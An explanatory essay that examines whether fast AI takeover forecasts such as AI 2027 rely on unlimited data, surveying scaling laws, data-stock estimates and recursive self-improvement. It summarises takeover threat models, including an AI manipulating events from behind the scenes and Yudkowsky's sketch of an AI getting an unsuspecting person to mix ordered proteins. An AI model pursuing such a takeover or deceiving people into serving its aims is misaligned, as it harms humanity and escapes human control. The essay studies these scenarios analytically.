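# Does the AGI takeover scenario depend on unlimited data?

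## What a fast AI takeover scenario claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In an AI takeover scenario, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. In the fast versions, AI goes from matching human researchers to being something people can no longer stop in only months or a few years. This happens so quickly because AI systems take over the work of building AI systems, and each generation builds a more capable one. The forecast *AI 2027* and the essay *Situational Awareness* both start from this premise, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer.

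Critics reply that AI systems learn from data, and that useful data is scarce and slow to collect. It is hard to test that reply against the story as a whole, because the story combines four claims that depend on data in different ways:

1. AI automates AI research.
2. The automated research speeds itself up.
3. The resulting system outperforms people in nearly every field.
4. Such a system could take control from people.

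Each claim builds on the one before it, but a reader can accept the early claims and reject the later ones. AI might take over AI research while progress stays at a steady pace. AI might also become a superb researcher but remain a poor surgeon or negotiator.

### Where the four claims come from

The oldest part of the scenario is the idea of a self-accelerating process. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

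Good's argument begins with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. Present-day versions begin with AI that excels at AI research and surpasses people in other fields only at the end of the process. This starting point is easier to reach, since AI companies hold a great deal of data about their own work. But it adds a step that Good's argument did not need, from excelling at AI research to excelling at everything else.

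AI research is partly automated. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 statement that its Claude models had written 80% of the company's merged code. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. Those judgments may be the hard part to automate. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, the questions behind unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how far automation can go, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center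 for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

Older doubts about an intelligence explosion concerned hardware, since better chips take a long time to design and manufacture. The recent version relies on software alone. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, holds the stock of chips constant and examines whether AI could keep improving AI through better software. Once AI can do all of AI research, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Their discoveries make the next automated researchers more capable or cheaper to run, so the effective workforce grows without new chips. But discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Based on past rates of improvement, Forethought judged that it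 probably would, and that dramatically better systems could follow within months.

The best evidence on this speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). AI itself probably accounts for most of the gain. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to data.

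A doubled pace of research shows that AI helps, but an intelligence explosion requires each step of progress to speed up the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, found systems that, in limited settings, improve how they produce their next improvement. It found no study establishing that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

The third claim describes superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the fast scenarios, AI researchers get there by inventing a more sample-efficient way to learn, meaning one that acquires a skill from little data. Transformer points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more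 practice for its cars. An AI with a human-like learning method could learn law or medicine from a modest number of real examples, supplemented by synthetic data, which is training data that an AI system produces.

Bostrom also supplied the standard term for the last claim, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020), in a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, add that the threshold depends on the surroundings, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the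 world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave the project under discussion, with its billion-dollar budget, smaller than the world's militaries. Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, suggested in the same thread that a takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them or manipulating events from behind the scenes.

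For a takeover to happen, an AI system must be able to seize control and have goals that lead it to do so. Whether training would give it such goals is widely debated in AI alignment. Automation is relevant to that debate because, as AISI observes, the more of the work of AI development AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. Data limits mainly affect how capable the systems become and how soon.

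### How a language model is made

The AI systems in these scenarios descend from today's large language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run text through the model, much of it from the internet, and the model predicts each next token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages and develops some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict text.

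Training an AI model takes compute, or calculation, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. More compute with similar methods can change what a model can do. As Forethought notes, OpenAI's GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced babble.

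Developers can forecast part of this improvement with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the prediction errors of models of many sizes trained on varying amounts of text. The error falls smoothly as models, data and compute grow, but each further reduction requires a larger increase than the last. Model size and data need to grow together. Making a model larger helps less and less if it is trained on the same text repeatedly, so the supply of text matters even to a company with plenty of chips.

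A pretrained model continues text, which isn't enough to do a job well, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes the patterns behind successful attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program that checks the answer or runs the code. Salvaggio credits this technique with many of the recent gains in those two fields. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, progress in general increasingly comes from training after the initial stage.

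A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring. Transformer compares it to a video game that the AI can replay potentially billions of times to learn what raises its score. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. Such environments reduce the dependence on written text, but they are also a form of training data, and someone has to devise the tasks and write scoring rules that reward the right behaviour.

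Software progress means that reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. An OpenAI analysis cited by Forethought found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Both better algorithms and better training data contribute to such gains, and the usual measurements do not separate the two. A software intelligence explosion can therefore depend on data even if it needs no new chips.

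### Three ways to run short of data

A data shortage can be one of quantity, quality or coverage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes this distinction and credits it to Herbie Bradley.

A developer lacks quantity when it needs more data of a kind it already has. For example, a company that has trained on all of Wikipedia may want more articles like it. A developer lacks quality when it needs better demonstrations of skills its data already contains. A company with plenty of mathematics from the web may want experts' step-by-step solutions to difficult problems. A developer lacks coverage when its data does not show a skill at all. A company may own thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one, and even a thousand times more finished spreadsheets would not supply the missing steps.

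All three shortages can hinder the automation of AI research. According to Forethought, limits on quantity and quality already reduce what developers gain from scaling up pretraining. Gaps in coverage could be a larger obstacle, because code is abundant but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiment is worth running. If models transfer little of what they learn between environments, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

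Once AI research is speeding itself up, the quantity of data matters less, at least on Forethought's account, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Data quality becomes harder to raise, because developers have so far improved their data largely by drawing on what human experts know or have built, and an AI that surpasses the best experts must construct better examples itself. Coverage also suffers. Today's models learned about current AI techniques from millions of tutorials, blog posts and pieces of code, which won't exist for techniques that an AI has only just invented.

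The data for training an AI to surpass people in nearly every field falls short mainly in coverage. Much of what people do at work leaves no usable record, from operating factory machines to following a firm's unwritten procedures. How serious this is depends on sample efficiency, meaning how few examples a system needs to learn a skill. Taking control would draw on some of the least documented skills, such as outmanoeuvring governments that are on their guard. An AI might compensate for the missing data by planning or by using human allies.

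### Failure or delay

Limited data could make one of the four links fail, or only make it take longer. The difference is clearest for the research that speeds itself up. Suppose that with ample data, three successive generations of AI would take eight, four and two months to develop. Forethought considers a handicap that might make every step take 50% longer. The three generations would then take twelve, six and three months, and progress would still accelerate. Suppose instead that the shortage worsens as AI advances, leaving the first generation unaffected, doubling the time for the second and quadrupling it for the third. Each generation would then take eight months, so AI would keep improving but there would be no intelligence explosion.

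The claims that AI will automate research and become superior across fields would fail if some necessary skill stayed out of reach because nobody could collect or generate the data for it. Few participants in the debate predict such a permanent barrier. Transformer found that the two camps disagree far more about when than about whether, with one side expecting the world to start changing within months of automated research and the other allowing five years, twenty or longer. But a delay that long could break the last link, a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, because twenty years would give governments and rival developers time to catch up.

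## What the scenarios assume about data

Critics often say that the takeover scenario presumes unlimited data. That phrase can mean at least four things:

1. Data has no limit, so developers never run out.
2. Data grows as fast as compute. The supply is finite, but each larger training run still finds enough new material to make good use of its chips.
3. Developers can turn compute into data. When recorded text runs out, AI systems write more of it or practise on tasks with automatic scoring.
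4. A good enough learner needs very little data.

The best-known takeover forecasts accept that data is finite. A forecast that assumes a good learner needs little data can predict a fast takeover without assuming that data is plentiful. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that developers were running out of internet data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledged a theoretical limit on what anyone can learn from finite evidence in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) and the essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Ajeya Cotra's report *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a training project that must pay for a huge amount of human work. *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo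 and Lifland's supplement to *AI 2027*, discusses gathering human data as a possible bottleneck.

The objection that data is finite tells these writers nothing new. They are more exposed on the other three assumptions.

### Data that keeps pace with compute

Aschenbrenner makes his forecast by adding up orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with the savings from better algorithms. He finds 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, a period in which models went, by his comparison, from the level of a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expects another 3 to 6 in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of 5. He does not count the quantity of data separately. Developers could still collect more text during the earlier period, so extending the trend assumes that more text, or a substitute for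 it, will be available.

*The Data Wall is Important* criticises this kind of reasoning for trusting the straight line on the graph while ignoring that one of the factors behind it is running out. The criticism is fair to Aschenbrenner's calculation, but his chapter also discusses the problem in a passage called "The data wall". He notes that Meta's Llama 3 trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public archive of the web contains only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. He expects progress to level off without a new approach, despite massive investment, and sees "a very real chance" that language models will matter as much as the internet did but never become AGI. Still, he keeps his central estimate and only widens the range around it. He widens it in both directions because he thinks a good solution to the data problem could push models above the old trend.

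Other forecasts also measure progress in effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the history of these forecasts. Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a human brain, counted algorithmic progress as extra compute, and arrived at a median date of 2050 for AGI. Later models by Tom Davidson and by the research group Epoch AI set the training requirement the same way and added the speed-up from automated AI research. Measuring progress with a single number is convenient, but it can hide a shortage of data. Unless the forecaster adds a separate limit for data, a company with plenty of chips and too little text looks as well placed as one with enough of both.

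In her takeover report, Cotra assumes that money can buy the data. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, first to predict text and video and then to imitate people working at a computer. Alex then practises on mathematics puzzles, games, software and business advice, and people judge much of its work. Cotra assumes that this method, with a larger model and harder tasks but no new principle, will eventually produce AI that can advance science on its own. She says she won't defend this assumption. She thinks a team with a suitable network, enough compute and the money to hire all those people could plausibly start right away, though the project would be enormous.

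Cotra does assume an adequate supply of data, but this doesn't refute her argument, which is conditional. She concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if the training method works, companies race ahead and their safety efforts stay basic. A lasting data shortage would mean that the first condition fails. Her main forecast is also closer to the critics' picture than the Magma story is. She expects slower progress, with leading systems that have built up many years of training from the real-world use of their predecessors. She chose the simpler Magma story because it is easier to analyse and because she gave transformative AI more than a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, in which case it would more likely come about in roughly this way.

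### Turning compute into data

Aschenbrenner hopes developers can get past the data wall by having models learn more as people do. He compares training a language model to skimming a dense mathematics textbook, whereas a student reads a couple of pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, and keeps trying the exercises until the material makes sense. He argues that developers could use compute for something similar, having models reason about a text and practise on problems so that they learn more from the same text. Developers could also improve the training data, since much of the internet is junk. A model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, but only on excellent text, might be far more capable.

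He had little direct evidence that this would work, because AI companies had stopped publishing such research. He relied on the confidence of insiders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and on deep learning's record of overcoming supposed barriers. That record justifies some optimism, but this barrier may differ from the earlier ones.

Part of the prediction has since come true. In a 2026 piece for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of making synthetic data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. Patel considers more and better data, and the compute used to produce it, the main source of recent progress, but finds it unclear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data. If Patel is right, developers can now use compute to produce data in fields where automatic scoring works, but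 Aschenbrenner's other hope, that a model could learn far more from the same textbook, remains unproven.

Kokotajlo and Lifland depend on the same conversion. They respond to an objection based on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps can go faster. According to the objection, if gathering human data takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, research as a whole can't go more than ten times faster. They reply that an AI with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could make up for a slow step elsewhere. About human data itself, they say only that synthetic data will probably ease the bottleneck.

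Elsewhere in the forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the problem more carefully, though under the heading of training environments. They start with an AI that outdoes the best human programmers at the coding involved in AI research. To outdo the best researchers as well, it may need practice on new tasks, such as replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs. They put the chance that it needs this practice at 55%. They warn that correct answers for scoring such tasks seem very hard to obtain, which could be "a huge conceptual blocker". But they point out that many coding tasks have the same problem. For example, there is no simple test of whether a program captures what a scientist intended, so whatever method worked for coding might work again.

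They give another 30% to a deeper scientific obstacle, such as a learning method that needs too much data. They estimate that human researchers would take about five years to overcome it, with a range of 2 to 15. In their model, AI makes research 5 times faster at the start of this stage and 25 times faster at the end, which would shrink five years to one year or less. So they allow for a data shortage, but they assume AI would speed up the search for a solution about as much as it speeds up other AI research.

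### Learning from little data

Humans learn from little data, which shows that efficient learning is possible but not how long it would take to reproduce in a machine. Many people nonetheless think the human example means a data shortage won't matter. The blogger dynomight reports their argument that people have excellent language and reasoning although they see far less text than a language model does. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue allows that much more efficient methods might exist, but warns that such fundamental progress is slow and hard to predict.

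In *AI 2027*, the AI systems need about as much data at the start of 2027 as the models of 2025 did, but by the end of the year they learn more efficiently than people. The feedback loop therefore starts without a breakthrough in learning and later produces one. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, sets out the scenario's best-known argument for speed, which is that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently. Using compute more efficiently does not necessarily mean learning more from each example.

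The final stage in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast runs from an AI that is vastly better than people at AI research to one that is vastly better at every cognitive task. They expect many research skills to transfer to other fields, especially if the AI has trained in environments that teach general skills. They estimate that human researchers working alone would need a median of 95 years for this stage, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They then assume that AI makes progress 250 times faster at the start of the stage and 2,000 times faster at the end, which reduces the median to about two months (0.16 years).

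That result changes greatly if AI cannot speed up even a small part of the work. If just 1% of the 95 years is spent collecting data from hospitals, factories or courts at a pace set by the outside world, that part alone would take nearly a year, about six times as long as the forecast allows for the entire stage.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), disputes this stage in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, which is why their abilities are so uneven, and that stories like *AI 2027* sometimes read as if the unevenness would end once AI research was automated. He adds that better sample efficiency can't help where the relevant data doesn't exist, since a learner that gets a thousand times more from each example still gets nothing from zero examples. Depue makes the same point. Reed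 also considers the reply that an AI could leave the data centre and learn new skills on the job. He answers that to develop a good method for this, the automated researchers would need to test it on a varied set of real problems, which they wouldn't have.

Reed's criticism is fairer than the general charge of assuming unlimited data, because it concerns a claim that Kokotajlo and Lifland actually make. Their estimate of how well skills transfer is an acknowledged guess, and much of the last stage's speed depends on it. The AI Futures Project has since become more cautious for a different reason. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) places full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI in the research leading up to that point.

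Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* makes the stronger claim that minds much smarter than ours could learn from less evidence than people need, and says the theoretical limits "seem very high". It also argues that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive to run, so an AI that can build it must generalise from practice in cheaper settings. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI's good behaviour would have to generalise just as far, into situations too dangerous to test. Far from assuming unlimited data, this argument starts from the premise that the most important data is too expensive to collect. Its weak point is the belief that an AI can generalise as far as the task requires, even if some of the necessary facts have never been measured.

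### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's boldest statement about learning from little evidence is *That Alien Message*, a story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over a month and a half they spell out about four million bits, which form a picture-like grid. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. From the first few, physicists work out much of the physics of a world with more dimensions than ours. Its inhabitants are rather slow-witted and are running the humans' universe as a computer simulation. Humanity studies their psychology, talks its way onto their internet and builds its own machines in their world before the aliens notice anything. The humans represent a superintelligence, and the aliens represent us.

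Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one. One frame might be enough if it also saw how a blade of grass bends.

The reasoning behind this comes from information theory. A bit answers one yes-or-no question, and on average it can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can therefore reduce the possibilities about a thousandfold, and n bits can reduce them by a factor of 2^n. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of reasoning, considers every hypothesis that a computer could express and favours simpler ones, so a law of nature that takes k bits to write down starts with a probability of roughly 2^-k. About k perfectly informative bits would then be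 enough to make the true law the leading hypothesis. If the laws of physics fit into, for illustration, 10,000 bits, a picture of four million bits could in principle contain hundreds of times more evidence than the reasoner needs.

But a bit is informative only if the competing laws predict different values for it. Yudkowsky himself notes that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that nearly all the bits in a video of an apple are uninformative in this sense.

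titotal agrees that an AI could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, an AI could work out that solid objects exist and that they occupy three dimensions. A third frame could show that speed can change. After that, the returns fall quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

Even steady acceleration takes more than three frames to confirm. If the AI tracks only the apple's height, any three measurements taken at different times fit a constant acceleration, so it needs at least a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. More frames can confirm that it is, but they can't show the cause. As titotal points out, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or some hidden property like electric charge might pull objects down.

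Newton's explanation, that all masses attract each other, looks worse than these at first. Two apples that fall side by side don't visibly move together, and the theory needs an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. The apples do attract each other, but if each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force is only a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. A webcam pointed at an apple doesn't record the evidence needed to measure such a force or to tell Einstein's theory from Newton's. To measure the force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a massive ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. Telling the two theories apart required centuries of observations of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight passing close to the Sun during an eclipse.

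titotal illustrates the post with one picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so no amount of study could show from the pictures which theory holds in the world outside the computer.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he claimed less than this. He wrote that the machine would be considering general relativity, while titotal takes him to mean that it would find the theory fairly likely. A mind that knew enough geometry might well include Einstein's equations in a long list of candidates, because they fit a falling apple as well as Newton's do. But to build something, an AI has to identify which candidate is true. A summary on the LessWrong wiki claims more modestly that one or two frames could reveal principles "on the order of Galilean gravity", which means little more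 than constant acceleration. Apart from the exact number of frames, titotal accepts this claim.

The same limit appears in Yudkowsky's story. After the first grid, almost all the brainpower on Earth goes into the problem for ten years, and two rival theories remain. The first 128 bits of the second grid discredit one of them.

If two theories predict the same observations, no reasoner can tell from those observations which is true. Someone has to observe something about which the theories make different predictions, and that may require a special instrument, a carefully isolated experiment or a long wait. Intelligence still helps a great deal in choosing the experiment and in learning more from the result. titotal expects that an AI with the same experiments could have discovered the laws of physics far faster than people did.

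The apple argument also substitutes thinking for data, and it requires an enormous amount of thinking. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit is a reasoner with infinite computing power. Even the humans in his story have ten years to study each frame, and they escape over three alien days that last half a billion years for them. A real AI would have to do that thinking on a finite number of chips. The criticism that Yudkowsky treats a resource as unlimited therefore fits computing power better than data.

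The AIs in the takeover scenarios start out knowing more than the machine with the webcam, as titotal acknowledges. They would have read about Cavendish's experiment and Einstein's equations, and they could ask people to run new experiments. The limit matters for facts that nobody has recorded and that can't be inferred from recorded ones, such as how an untested molecule behaves in the body. In Yudkowsky's takeover sketch in *AGI Ruin*, an AI orders custom proteins from online laboratories and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them, which starts the construction of a tiny factory. Whether it could do this without many rounds of failed experiments depends on how much of the necessary chemistry can be inferred from existing measurements.

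## How much text exists, and what extra compute buys once it is used up

Aschenbrenner's forecast extends a trend from years when developers could always find more text. Once developers have used all the text, a company that keeps adding chips can still train larger models or train on the same text repeatedly. Researchers have measured how much this helps, though mostly in models far smaller than the leading ones.

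### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how a developer should divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their work. Their scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they built to test it:

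L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not train on. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to their training runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the three terms:

- E is the error that no model can remove, because the next word of a text is rarely certain.
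- A/N^α is the error that comes from having a model too small to represent all the patterns in language.
- B/D^β is the error that comes from training on too little text.

In their own experiments, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found E = 1.35, A = 205, α = 0.283, B = 16,597 and β = 0.435. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens of text, these values give

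L = 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.69 = 2.71

With a loss of 2.71, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 15. A developer would need almost five times as much text to halve the last term.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues got the lowest loss by increasing model size and text in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The text a developer needs therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute requires ten times more text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, using a similar amount of compute but four times as much data.

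The formula assumes a supply of fresh text because D treats new and repeated tokens the same. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model on its data only once, so they didn't need to distinguish the two. A developer who follows the formula and needs twice as many tokens has to find twice as much new text. If there is no more to find, a larger model still reduces the middle term, but the loss can never fall below E + B/D^β, which is 2.04 in the example above.

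### Compute is outgrowing text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold. At these rates, text would grow by 16% and compute 1,024-fold over five years, so compute per token of web text would grow almost 900-fold. Epoch AI now estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, compute per token would grow about 2,700-fold in five years.

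The shortage of text would be much smaller than either figure, because the need for text grows only with the square root of compute. If compute grows 1,024-fold, developers need 32 times as much text under the Chinchilla rule. The web would supply 1.16 times as much, leaving them short by a factor of about 28. The shortage would be that large only if they had already used everything on the web when the five years began. They haven't, so when text becomes scarce depends on how much exists.

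Text runs short much earlier in some areas than in others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematics, medicine, high-quality code and languages other than English as areas where data is already scarce.

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate. The researchers, from Epoch AI and elsewhere, substantially revised it in 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

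Much of this text is too poor to be useful. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because developers can train a model on the same text more than once. They estimated the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

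The largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and stood at 10 to 15 trillion tokens in early 2024. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of compute to forecast when a single training run would use the full stock of text. They gave an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

The forecast also depends on how developers train their models. Many use more text and a smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to serve to customers. If they raise the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold, the median date moves from 2028 to 2027.

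In the 2022 version, the researchers wrongly predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. They had assumed that about half of the good text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate of usable text fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from repeated text raised it by another factor of two to five. These better ways of using text postponed the forecast by four years, though the web itself had hardly changed.

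Other sources of human data would postpone the shortage less. Private messages and closed social media platforms might hold enough text for another year and a half, if developers could overcome the legal and privacy problems. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and videos to about 1,350 trillion, which they consider too little to prevent a shortage. They also calculate that ten million hired writers, typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

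Models could keep improving for a while even with no new text. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate what happens if the dataset stays at 300 trillion tokens while models keep growing. They found that the gains level off after matching about two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, which is a little over three years of growth if compute increases fourfold a year.

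### The forecast so far

The forecast window opened in 2026, and there is no public evidence that any developer has used the full stock. In Epoch AI's list of training datasets, which runs to August 2025, the largest size that a developer clearly disclosed is 36 trillion tokens, for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion a year earlier, so the increase almost exactly matches the projected 2.4-fold growth.

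The list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be half the effective stock. This is probably an estimate rather than a figure OpenAI disclosed. It is close to the model's training compute divided by the compute needed per token, and the list gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day.

If the trend had continued, the largest datasets would have passed 80 trillion tokens in the spring of 2026. The published figures after Qwen3 are lower. Moonshot pretrained *Kimi K2* (2025) on 15.5 trillion tokens, and GLM 4.5 used 23 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from August 2026, gives 12.5 trillion, which its developers estimate would be more than 15 trillion under the counting method used for comparable models. Developers may have stopped at these sizes because good text was getting scarce, they could not afford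 longer training runs, or they preferred a smaller and better selection. The American companies with the largest budgets made none of these models and rarely publish the size of their datasets. The forecast is therefore still open, and its median date of 2028 remains plausible.

The 300 trillion figure counts the same text several times, so comparing a dataset with it makes text look more plentiful than it is. Without that repetition, the indexed web has roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of usable text. Qwen3's dataset was between a fifth and seven-tenths of that size. How much training text is left therefore depends heavily on whether repeated text is as useful as Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

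### Repeating the same text

They took their estimate of how much models gain from repeated text from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of the question. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on new text throughout and others on several complete passes, called epochs, through a smaller collection.

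Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion unique tokens, and an identical model trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Returns diminished after four passes. According to the summary of these results in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), gains remained worthwhile up to about 16 passes and ended at around 40.

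To describe this pattern, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes after the first. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. When R is small, an extra pass counts for nearly as much as new text. When R is large, the expression in brackets approaches 1, so D′ approaches, but never exceeds, U × (1 + R*). Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at about 15, so repeating a collection of text could make it worth at most about 16 times its size in new text.

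Getting the most from a small collection of text takes a lot of compute. With 100 million tokens, the best results came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes over the data as a compute-efficient run. This took about 7,000 times as much compute and cut the loss by more than half.

In the formula, extra passes can also become useless but never harmful, whereas some of the real models got worse when they trained for too long. These models overfitted, which means they memorised their training text and became less accurate on new text. Later researchers have concentrated on preventing this.

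### Getting more from a fixed collection

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with unlimited compute but limited text. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words. With the usual training methods, extra passes over the text eventually increased the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of the problem came from a setting called weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters slightly towards zero during training and makes memorisation harder. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that the best value for the larger models was more than 30 times higher. Once they raised it and adjusted the learning rate and number of passes to suit, bigger models were consistently better. They extended the curve to estimate that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

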